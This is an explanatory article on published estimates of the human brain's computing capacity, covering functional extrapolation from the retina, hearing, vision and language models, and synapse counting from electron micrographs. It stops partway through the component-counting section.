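# Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity and why they differ

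## What it means to state a brain's computing speed

Estimates of the human brain's computing capacity state how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, lists more than twenty, the earliest by the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958. Much of their appeal came from forecasting, since anyone who knew the required speed could extend the trend in computer hardware to predict the year machines would reach it. The roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, to get about 10^14 operations per second (a one followed by fourteen zeros). A much higher estimate, about 10^19, is based on the fine structure of nerve tissue in electron micrographs, which are sharp enough to show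 single junctions between nerve cells.

The two figures are five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, and published estimates span a wider range. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. The group compiled these from other people's work without vetting them, and has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It says some of them do not look credible even at first glance. Some of the spread comes from ignorance about the brain, but more comes from disagreement, often unstated, about what a matching computer would have to do.

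### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives and sends electrical and chemical signals. Its branching dendrites take in signals from other neurons, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries its own signals away. There is a small voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This pulse is called a spike. It travels down the axon to the axon's endings. Each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a thin gap. There the spike can release molecules of neurotransmitter, which cross the gap and slightly raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage.

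Modellers usually sum up the size of that nudge in one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with past activity on both sides of the synapse, which is part of how a brain learns. Real synapses are more complicated than a single number can capture. Carlsmith reports that a spike releases neurotransmitter only with some probability, under 10 percent at some synapses and over 90 percent at others. Neurons also influence one another through diffusing chemicals, direct electrical contacts and perhaps the glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Researchers disagree about how many of these details a computer would have to include.

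The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts about 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head with only a tenth of the brain's volume; 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer; and fewer than 1 billion everywhere else. The total is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four male brains, with a mean of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With only four brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. Another group later used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Goriely considered brain weight, age, sex and laboratory error as explanations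 for the difference but could not settle on any of them. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of computing speed, since 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two.

Synapses are harder to count. They are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only with an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron on average, and 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. The most precise figure, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is 164 trillion (1.64 × 10^14), give or take 17 percent, but it covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

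Average firing rates are easier to dispute. A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to recover after a spike, which limits it to roughly 250 to 1,000 spikes per second. Some neurons exceed 100, but typical rates are far lower. Zanichelli and colleagues report baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in human patients with electrodes in the brain, rising to 10 or 20 in some cortical neurons during tasks. Even these averages are probably too high, because an electrode picks up busy neurons and misses quiet ones. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites evidence that about 90 percent of neurons are too quiet for such experiments to detect, and suggests dividing many measured averages by about ten.

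Energy use provides an independent check on firing rates, because every spike consumes energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. AI Impacts extended this estimate to the whole brain. The cortex fills about 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses 44 percent of its energy. If energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, the average across the brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per neuron per second. AI Impacts calls this calculation very rough, and its best guess is 0.1 to 2. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1.

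Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. Several older estimates assumed 100 spikes per second, at least a hundred times the rate used here. Such assumptions may not be apparent from the total. In *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, the computer scientist Adams (2013) combined 100 spikes per second with a count of only a billion neurons. His count is too low and his rate too high by about the same factor, so his result looks unremarkable.

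### Operations and the units for counting them

An operation is one elementary step of a computer, not a biological event such as a spike arriving at a synapse, and authors count different things as operations. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command to a processor, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. His estimate of 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. Many later authors use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number consists of some digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23, and a floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

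An instruction and a FLOP are different amounts of work, and conversions between them are rough. Other authors count calculations, synaptic events or bits, and the choice of unit can change a figure greatly. Robert Freitas's 1996 estimate, which Carlsmith quotes, was 10^14 bits per second. Freitas then converted the same estimate to about 10^12 operations per second by dividing by 64, the number of bits that a large supercomputer handled at a time.

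FLOP measures a total, like the distance a car has covered, while FLOP/s measures a rate, like the car's speed. A computer running at a constant 10^14 FLOP/s completes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP in a day.

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses for each number. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers and a half-precision FLOP uses 16-bit ones. Brains seem to need less precision. Carlsmith cites estimates of at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse and 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, and guesses that 8 bits, which can distinguish 256 values, would be enough. Since chips generally perform low-precision arithmetic faster, a speed doesn't determine how large a machine is needed unless the precision is also given.

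Differences between powers of ten are easy to underestimate. A job that takes a 10^19 FLOP/s machine one second would take a 10^14 FLOP/s machine 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. In 2020, a single V100 graphics processor, which cost around $10,000, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. The supercomputer El Capitan reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the 100,000 chips of Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. However, they write that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than arithmetic speed does.

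### Three questions about a computer

Every figure for the brain's computing speed describes how fast a computer must be to match the brain in some respect. The brain has no FLOP/s rate of its own that could be measured like its weight or energy use, because it has no central clock and executes no list of instructions. Estimates use at least three different standards for a match: the computer must do what the brain does, reproduce the way the brain does it, or equal the most that physics would let the brain do.

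A pocket calculator illustrates the difference. Suppose its owner adds two numbers once a second. A computer that only has to give the same sums needs one operation per second. An engineer might instead want a computer to simulate the calculator's circuits as they work. If the chip has 5,000 transistors, and the program spends 100 operations on each of them at each of 10,000 time steps per second, the computer needs 5 billion operations per second. A physicist might ask how many elementary steps the battery could power. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, so a calculator that draws a ten-thousandth of a watt could erase at most about 3 × 10^16 bits per second. All three numbers are correct for the same calculator. They differ because they measure different things, not because anyone is unsure how the calculator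 works.

A computer does what a brain does if it produces the same kinds of outputs from the same inputs, by any method. For instance, it might read a description of a software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Carlsmith uses this definition and points out that evidence from the brain can at best show that some speed is enough. The minimum may be much lower, because the brain's way of doing a task may not be the most efficient one. Moravec's comparison with the retina also uses this definition.

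Reproducing how the brain works is a stricter demand. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, while an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

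The computing speed an emulation needs depends on its level of detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. Hardware needs remain "radically uncertain", in the words of Zanichelli and colleagues, because nobody yet knows which level is detailed enough. A working emulation would also perform the brain's tasks, so its speed would be enough for them, though it might be many times more than they need.

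The brain's energy supply of about 20 watts puts a physical limit on its computing speed. Carlsmith cites a 2016 calculation by Sandberg, based on Landauer's principle, that puts this limit at about 10^22 irreversible operations (steps that erase information) per second. The brain may work far below that limit, as any real calculator does.

An engineer can say which voltages in a calculator represent digits and which are side effects, but neuroscientists cannot yet do the same for most of the brain. Carlsmith describes a 2017 test in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, the processor in several early home computers. They could observe and alter anything in it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but gave no useful account of how the chip processes information. Without such an account of the brain, experts rely on default assumptions.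 Some start from simple neuron models that have had some success and ask for evidence that the models omit anything important. Others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that a given simplification is safe. The two groups can therefore reach very different speed estimates from the same findings.

AI Impacts' range of 10^12 to 10^28 combines estimates of different things. Both ends come from a table that Sandberg and Bostrom compiled. The bottom figure is the low end of an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who used a comparison with the retina to estimate the computing needed to do what the brain does. The top figure is a 2006 estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who treated microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, as stores of bits that switch within nanoseconds. The top figure deserves little weight because Carlsmith attributes 10^21 to the same work, seven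 orders of magnitude less, and because 10^28 is a million times the energy ceiling, so the brain lacks the energy to erase a bit at every switch.

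## Estimates from functions that computers can reproduce

Programmers have reproduced the work of a few parts of the nervous system, though not of a whole brain. Functional extrapolation takes the computing speed that is enough for a program to do one part's job and multiplies it by the brain's size relative to that part. The result is an estimate for the whole brain. Only the program's outputs have to match the part's, so nobody using the method has to decide which details of a neuron matter. However, people have to understand the part's job, and the method works only if the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size.

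### The retina and Moravec's 10^14

These estimates usually use the retina, because researchers can reach it easily and understand it better than almost any other nervous tissue. It is a thin sheet of about 100 million neurons. Most of them are photoreceptors, which turn light into electrical signals. Bipolar cells collect signals from small patches of photoreceptors, while horizontal cells average over wider patches. Amacrine cells combine these results and compare them with those from a moment earlier. About a million ganglion cells then send the results to the brain along their axons, which form the optic nerve.

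A typical ganglion cell compares the light at the centre of a small patch of the image with the light around it. It responds weakly to uniform light across the patch and strongly to a boundary between light and dark. Other ganglion cells respond to changes over time, and so to movement. The brain therefore receives about a million continuous signals about edges and motion rather than a copy of the image.

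Moravec's robots had to find edges and motion in video images too, so he knew roughly what the job cost a computer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he put it at about 100 instructions for each detection. He assumed that the retina processes about ten images per second, which is near the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. The whole calculation has two lines:

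- retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS
- brain: 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS

The 100,000 is his ratio of the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, to the retina's.

This was his third estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s he had compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and reached about 10^12 per second. In the 1980s he estimated 10^13 from the retina. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) uses the same 10^9 for the retina as the later article, so the rise from 10^13 to 10^14 came entirely from a larger multiplier. Moravec wrote in 1989 that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, and he chose 10,000 as a "compromise factor". In 2004 he remembered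 having scaled by neuron count alone, but that would have given 10^12, so the 1989 account fits the 10^13 estimate better.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He wrote that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time, as an edge detector does. His figure therefore doesn't indicate how much computing power it would take to simulate every neuron individually.

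Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special-purpose chips that handled chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, about a thirtieth of his 100 million MIPS estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the near-even match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If Deep Blue had needed a hundredth of the computing, Moravec could have assumed an efficiency of 1/3,000 with as much justification. Carlsmith adds that evolution did not shape the brain to play board games or to multiply long numbers, which takes a great deal of neural activity but only a single computer operation. Seeing objects is a fairer test of what neurons can do.

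A second check compared speed with memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in the estimate. Computers of the time had about the same ratio. Moravec explained that this match is weak evidence, because people choose machines with that ratio to suit work at human pace, and other machines have very different ratios.

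### How much computing the retina does

The rate is less certain than the count of one million ganglion cells, which is the firmest number in the calculation. Separate pictures merge at about ten per second, but people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, as Carlsmith notes and Moravec acknowledged. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) uses a rate of 100 per second and counts 100 additions for each centre-surround comparison. Its estimate for the retina is therefore 10^6 × 100 × 100, or 10^10, additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure.

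Merkle then multiplied his retina estimate by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina. He assumed 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^10 to 10^12 in the brain, which gave a ratio of 100 to 10,000 and a final range of 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons in the brain, the ratio is 860 and the result is about 9 × 10^12. Merkle noted that his range agreed well with Moravec's estimate, which was then 10^13. The two estimates were not independent, however. Merkle cited Moravec's book for a fuller treatment of the approach, thanked him for comments, and took his higher rate from a private communication with Tom Binford, another computer-vision researcher. The estimates also agreed partly because two differences cancelled out. Merkle's estimate for the retina was ten times higher than Moravec's, and the middle of his range of multipliers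 was ten times lower.

The hundred instructions cover only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina computes more than that. Carlsmith lists several other abilities that neuroscientists have found. Some ganglion cells anticipate where a moving object is going, which makes up for the delay in turning light into signals. Some respond when a regular series of flashes stops. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and it helps suppress vision during the eye's rapid jumps. Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, which suggests that the retina has functions researchers haven't found yet.

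Given these discoveries, each output may take more than 100 instructions, but the number of outputs is unchanged because the optic nerve still has only a million fibres. The number of extra instructions depends on the function. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that adaptation to light needs only a simple model with three changing quantities, so it should add few.

Carlsmith used two artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples and pass numbers through layers of simple units, to estimate how much computation a retinal output requires. Researchers had trained both networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes and checked the predictions against recordings from the cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one in 2019 using recordings from salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recordings. The maximum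 possible was about 0.8, because the retina's own responses vary. Batty and colleagues built the other in 2017 using recordings from primate cells, and it captured about 80 percent of the variation that any model could have explained.

The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of activity in one cell. Most of that computation is in the first layer, and cells can share its output, so the computation per cell falls as the network predicts more cells at once. It is about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s for the 5 to 15 cells in a typical experiment, and about 10^7 FLOP/s for 2,500 cells, the number of points in the input image. Carlsmith used the lower figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for a million cells, but said he had no clear way to choose the number of cells. The primate network performs about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83-millisecond time step, or about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed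 that each cell needs its own network, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

Both results are far above Moravec's 10^9 because the networks update more often and use more operations per update. Moravec assumed ten updates a second, with 100 operations per cell in each. The salamander network updates 100 times a second and the primate network about 1,200 times, and both use about 100,000 operations per cell in each update. The salamander result is therefore 10 × 1,000, or 10^4, times Moravec's, and the primate result is 120 × 1,000, or about 10^5, times his.

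The networks update faster because their task is stricter. A program that reports an edge ten times a second doesn't need to track exactly when a cell fires, but a network that predicts the cell's activity has to follow it closely. If the brain uses that timing, Moravec left out something important; otherwise, the networks are reproducing detail that doesn't affect what a person sees.

The thousandfold difference in computation per update is harder to trust as a measure of what the task requires. The teams designed their networks to predict well, not to use little computation, and bigger networks generally predict better. Carlsmith compares them with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories. Processing ten pictures a second, it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. Its pictures are also larger, at 224 × 224 pixels in three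 colours, against 50 × 50 in black and white. It probably does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and it also names the object in the picture. Since the salamander network does less with a smaller image and uses more computation, it is unlikely to be near the minimum.

The networks might also use less computation than fully reproducing the retina's output would require. Their predictions are imperfect, and nobody knows which errors would affect a person's sight. They learned from a narrow set of scenes and do not adjust to changing light. They predict each cell separately, though the brain may use patterns across many cells. Carlsmith treats their high figures as weak evidence, mainly because he is unsure what running them for a whole retina would involve. Estimates for the retina alone, a well-studied tissue, range from 10^9 to 10^14, a gap as wide as the one between the two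 best-known estimates for the whole brain.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's multiplier of 100,000 is hard to reconcile with his own description of the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a square centimetre in area. A retina of a full square centimetre would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that size. For the ratio to reach 100,000, the retina's area would have to be only about a third of a square centimetre.

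The retina's area is at least twelve times what Moravec allowed. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its whole surface is π × 24², or about 1,800 square millimetres, and the retina lines roughly two-thirds of the inside, or about 1,200 square millimetres. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's figures, which Carlsmith uses for the low end of his volume ratio, include an area of 2,500 square millimetres, which is too large to fit in the eye. With an area of 1,200 square millimetres, the retina's volume is about 0.2 cubic centimetres at Sarpeshkar's average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or 0.6 at Moravec's half a millimetre. The brain is then about 2,500 to 8,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec's method of scaling the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by volume therefore gives 2.5 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^12 for the brain, slightly below his estimate of the 1980s.

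Carlsmith compared the two tissues in several ways, including by volume, and applied each comparison to Moravec's figure and to the two network models.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
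| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The upper end of the volume row uses Moravec's own figure of 100,000, which no longer holds once the retina's size is corrected. Without it, his column gives 10^12 to 10^13 for every basis except synapses. By Sarpeshkar's count, the retina has about a billion synapses, or ten per neuron, while neurons in the brain average 1,000 or more. If most computing happens at synapses, a typical brain neuron computes far more than a typical retinal one, and 10^14 is a reasonable result, though not for the reason Moravec gave. That conclusion depends on the retinal synapse count, whose origin Carlsmith could not establish.

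In the exchange published as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that structural differences between the tissues make comparing them by volume invalid, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so brains should maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. This is a good argument against counting neurons, but it does less to justify comparing the retina with the cortex, because the retina's shape and position constrained its evolution.

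Sandberg's neuron count makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his multiplier is smaller than Moravec's, which implies that the estimate is too large. His other objections do suggest that the estimate is too small. Evolution has tuned the retina closely to one set of tasks, and the retina has to be a flat sheet, which lengthens the distances between cells. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might do significantly more computing in the same space.

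Moravec accepted that the retina is untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. He thought 10^14 could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average brain tissue. He thought the figure could also be too low. The retina must be transparent because light passes through its other cells to reach the photoreceptors, and evolution may have found better designs in brain tissue without that limit.

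Retina specialists described further differences to Carlsmith. Signals in the retina travel mostly one way, from photoreceptors to ganglion cells, while the cortex has more connections and many feedback loops. The retina also probably changes less with experience. Carlsmith finds this difference especially important because any figure based on the retina may leave out the computation needed for learning. Still, several of the specialists were fairly comfortable with scaling up from the retina. Meister told him that the retina is not especially simple for a neural circuit, since it probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. None of the critics could say how large the difference in computing per unit of volume is, and until someone can, the differences in structure are not evidence for it.

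### Bostrom's argument from redundancy

Bostrom gave a reason to expect that the cortex, for its size, takes no more computation to imitate than the retina. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) compares Moravec's figure with a count of signals at synapses, about 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom took the count as a rough upper bound because it includes every signal, whether or not it is necessary. He attributed the thousandfold difference to redundancy: large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their message to stand out from the noise, whereas a computer has no such noise and can send the message once.

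On this view, the retina shows how much computation a program can save by replacing groups of neurons with more efficient equivalents. Bostrom expected the cortex to be, if anything, more redundant than the retina, because evolution and individual learning have presumably optimised low-level tasks such as detecting edges more thoroughly than higher thought. If so, programs could save at least as much in the cortex, and 10^14 would be enough for the whole brain.

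Some later evidence supports the idea of redundant neurons. Carlsmith cites work by Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) on local networks of thousands of neurons, whose activity varied in only about ten independent ways. A program might track those ten quantities and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith thought this could greatly lower the required speed and would have chosen it first for further study.

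Most of the thousandfold redundancy comes from the inflated firing rate in Bostrom's count. Bostrom multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the result is 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15, only about 3 to 25 times Moravec's figure of 10^14. The lower rate makes Moravec's figure easier to believe, because programs would no longer have to be a thousand times more efficient than the tissue they replace.

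A more basic difficulty is that programmers can exploit redundancy only if they know what the neurons do together. Programmers can write a short edge detector because they know what an edge is. Nobody has a comparable description for most of the cortex, and neurons that look redundant during one task may be needed for another, or for learning. Bostrom recognised part of this problem, writing that reaching 10^14 would require efficient substitutes for blocks of a thousand neurons, and that people might learn to make them only after building a machine of human-level intelligence by less efficient means. He therefore estimated that human-level intelligence requires a speed between 10^14 and 10^17.

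### Hearing, sight and language

Estimates from other parts of the nervous system can show whether the retina is a special case. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one from research on hearing. Lloyd Watts and his colleagues had written programs that reproduce what regions of the human auditory system do, including working out where a sound comes from. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil estimated that locating a sound takes 10^11 calculations per second and uses 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. He made a similar extrapolation from the cerebellum and got about 10^15. In a 2005 note, Bostrom cited the result from early auditory processing as agreeing with the one from the retina.

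Both calculations reach 10^14. The computing rate of the hearing programs was a hundred times Moravec's figure for the retina, but Kurzweil multiplied it by only 1,000, where Moravec multiplied by 100,000. If Kurzweil's 0.1 percent were 1 percent, his answer would be 10^13. If the retina is scaled by its proper volume, Moravec's answer falls to a few times 10^12, and the two estimates match less closely.

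For the cortex, which is more involved in thinking, the usual comparison is image recognition. By 2020, EfficientNet-B2 could include the right label among its first five guesses for about 95 percent of the photographs in a standard set, roughly what a human had scored on such a test. Processing one picture takes about 10^9 FLOP. People recognise about ten images a second, so Carlsmith used 10^10 FLOP/s as the starting point for this one visual skill.

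Some evidence suggests that such networks and the visual cortex work in related ways. In both, early stages respond to lines and edges at particular angles, and later ones to curves and colours. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to recognise objects to predict the firing of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, or V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex. The network's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in firing that the images could explain. But for almost half of the recorded neurons, the images explained less than 15 percent of the variation. Much of the activity in V1 evidently depends on something other than the images. In mice, it also depends on how the animal is moving and where it believes it is in a maze.

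Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing capacity by scaling up from the computing that EfficientNet-B2 uses. He tried three combinations of values for two quantities that nobody has measured: the share of the brain's capacity that goes into recognising images, and the extra computing the network would need to match human vision in every respect.

| | Share of the brain's capacity | Extra computing | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
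|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 1 percent (a tenth of the visual cortex) | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.1 percent (a hundredth of the visual cortex) | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003 to 0.03 percent (a hundredth of V1) | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The tenfold increase would allow for the eye's million output fibres, compared with about 150,000 numbers in the network's input. The hundredfold increase is roughly the extra computation needed by a larger network that handles unfamiliar photographs better. Carlsmith admitted that he had more or less made up the further factor of ten in the last row. He also doubted that the share has a true value, and compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, since a wheelbarrow does some of what a horse does without corresponding to any part of the horse.

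The choice of network matters as much as the choice of share. The blog post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses CoAtNet-7, a larger and more accurate network that needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per picture. It matches the network with the whole of V1, whose 280 million neurons are about 0.3 percent of the brain's 86 billion. At ten pictures a second, this gives 2.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s for V1 and 8 × 10^15 for the brain. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 gives about 3 × 10^12 for the brain. Both networks are roughly comparable to people at labelling photographs, yet the estimates differ by a factor of 2,600 because the last few points of accuracy take much more computation and nobody knows which network V1 resembles.

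That author came to doubt the comparison after collecting most of the figures, for reasons that apply to any estimate of this kind. The eye has about 120 million rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, while the network's pictures have about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also combines separate glimpses between eye movements into a scene, builds something like a model of the space around the viewer, and follows actions as they unfold. These differences suggest that the network does less than the visual system, which would make the estimate too low. Matching the network with V1 alone has the opposite effect, because object recognition also depends on later visual areas. Counting the neurons in those areas would reduce the multiplier and therefore the estimate.

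Eric Drexler extended the method to language in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and Carlsmith reports two of his comparisons. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which could approach or exceed human accuracy in transcribing speech, needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that transcription uses more than 0.1 percent of the brain's activity, so the whole brain would be equivalent to at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation uses 1 percent of the brain, the equivalent is 10^13 FLOP/s.

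From several such comparisons, Drexler concluded, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts, that a computer of 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds "the basic functional capacity of the human brain". He estimated a task's share of the brain from the activity that could be serving it at the time, not from the volume of a dedicated region. This suits language, which has no single organ comparable to the retina, but it leaves the share to judgement. If speech recognition took 0.001 percent of the brain's activity instead of 0.1 percent, the first comparison would give 10^14 FLOP/s, and the conclusion would still hold. It would fail only if the share were below one part in a million. Drexler's upper limit is therefore much more reliable than either of his specific figures, provided that the program does the whole human task. A program that only transcribes speech does less than that, because people who follow speech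 also grasp what the speaker means and intends.

### How much the agreement is worth

Moravec, Merkle, Kurzweil and Drexler all arrived at estimates between 10^12 and 10^15 operations per second, based on the retina, hearing and language. Their agreement is limited evidence because the estimates are not fully independent. Merkle drew on Moravec's work, and Bostrom's lower figure is Moravec's own. More important, they all assume that computing per neuron, or per unit of volume or activity, is about the same in the part studied as in the whole brain. *Ripples and Puddles*, a 2000 article by Moravec, openly states this assumption, saying that although most of the brain remains mysterious, all its neurons seem to work about as hard as those of the visual system. If the assumption is wrong, it affects every estimate, and adding more estimates of this kind would not reveal the mistake.

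The choice of brain functions also tends to make these estimates low. The method works only for tasks that some program already performs, and programmers first automated the tasks that needed little computation. Moravec could use edge detection in 1998 because computers of the time could do it, but he had no program for conversation or scientific reasoning whose computation he could count. The estimates may therefore describe the easier parts of the brain's work better than the harder ones. Better software could lower the estimates, however, because a program that performs a task rarely uses the least computation possible.

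These estimates are also limited because nobody has found a part of the brain that is both typical of the whole and separate enough to measure. Anatomists can measure the retina's share of the nervous system by weighing it and counting its cells, but the retina does little learning and has few of the looping connections found throughout the cortex. Recognising objects and translating sentences are much closer to what the rest of the cortex does, but guesses at the share of the brain they use span several orders of magnitude.

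Carlsmith therefore gives these estimates less weight than those that count synapses and neurons, for which he considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He does take image recognition as weak evidence that this range is not far too low. For the whole brain to need much more than 10^17 FLOP/s, EfficientNet-B2 would have to be doing only about a thousandth of the work of a network that covered just 1 percent of V1, which he finds unlikely. The network models of retinal cells, which scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, suggest instead that the range could be far too low. Models that predicted the same cells' responses equally well with less computation would remove this conflict.

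## Estimates from counting synapses in electron micrographs

Component counting estimates the brain's computing capacity by multiplying the number of synapses in the brain, the rate at which signals reach each synapse, and the number of operations a computer would use for each signal. The method works even for brain tissue whose function is unknown.

operations per second = synapses × signals per second at each synapse × operations per signal

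The calculation does not require guessing a region's share of the brain, but the estimator has to decide how much of a neuron's physiology a computer should reproduce. That decision sets the number of operations per signal, which ranges from one to a thousand in published estimates. The signal rate varies even more between estimates, while the number of synapses varies least because anatomists can count them with electron microscopes.

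### From slices of tissue to a count

A light microscope blurs anything smaller than 100 to 200 nanometres, and the thinnest axons and dendrites are about 100 nanometres across, so laboratories use electron microscopes to map them. They fix the tissue with chemicals to stop decay, then add a stain such as osmium tetroxide, which binds to the fatty membranes around cells. A machine cuts the hardened block into sections, often just tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one, showing the membranes as dark outlines. Software aligns the photographs and follows each outline from one section to the next to reconstruct the cells in three dimensions. A synapse appears as a close contact between two cells, with a cluster of vesicles (tiny sacs of neurotransmitter) on one side.

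People then have to check the tracing, because a single error can split a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this proofreading as a bottleneck, especially for the large and intricate neurons of mammals. Better microscopes and software have reduced the cost from about $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

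In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Merkle estimated what it would take to image a whole human brain with electron microscopes. He proposed cutting the brain into 70,000 sections, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and running 1,000 microscopes for three years. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the brain contains about 1.3 × 10^21 separate points, and he estimated that the raw images would total about 10^22 bits. He expected the project to be possible within one to two decades for less than a billion dollars.

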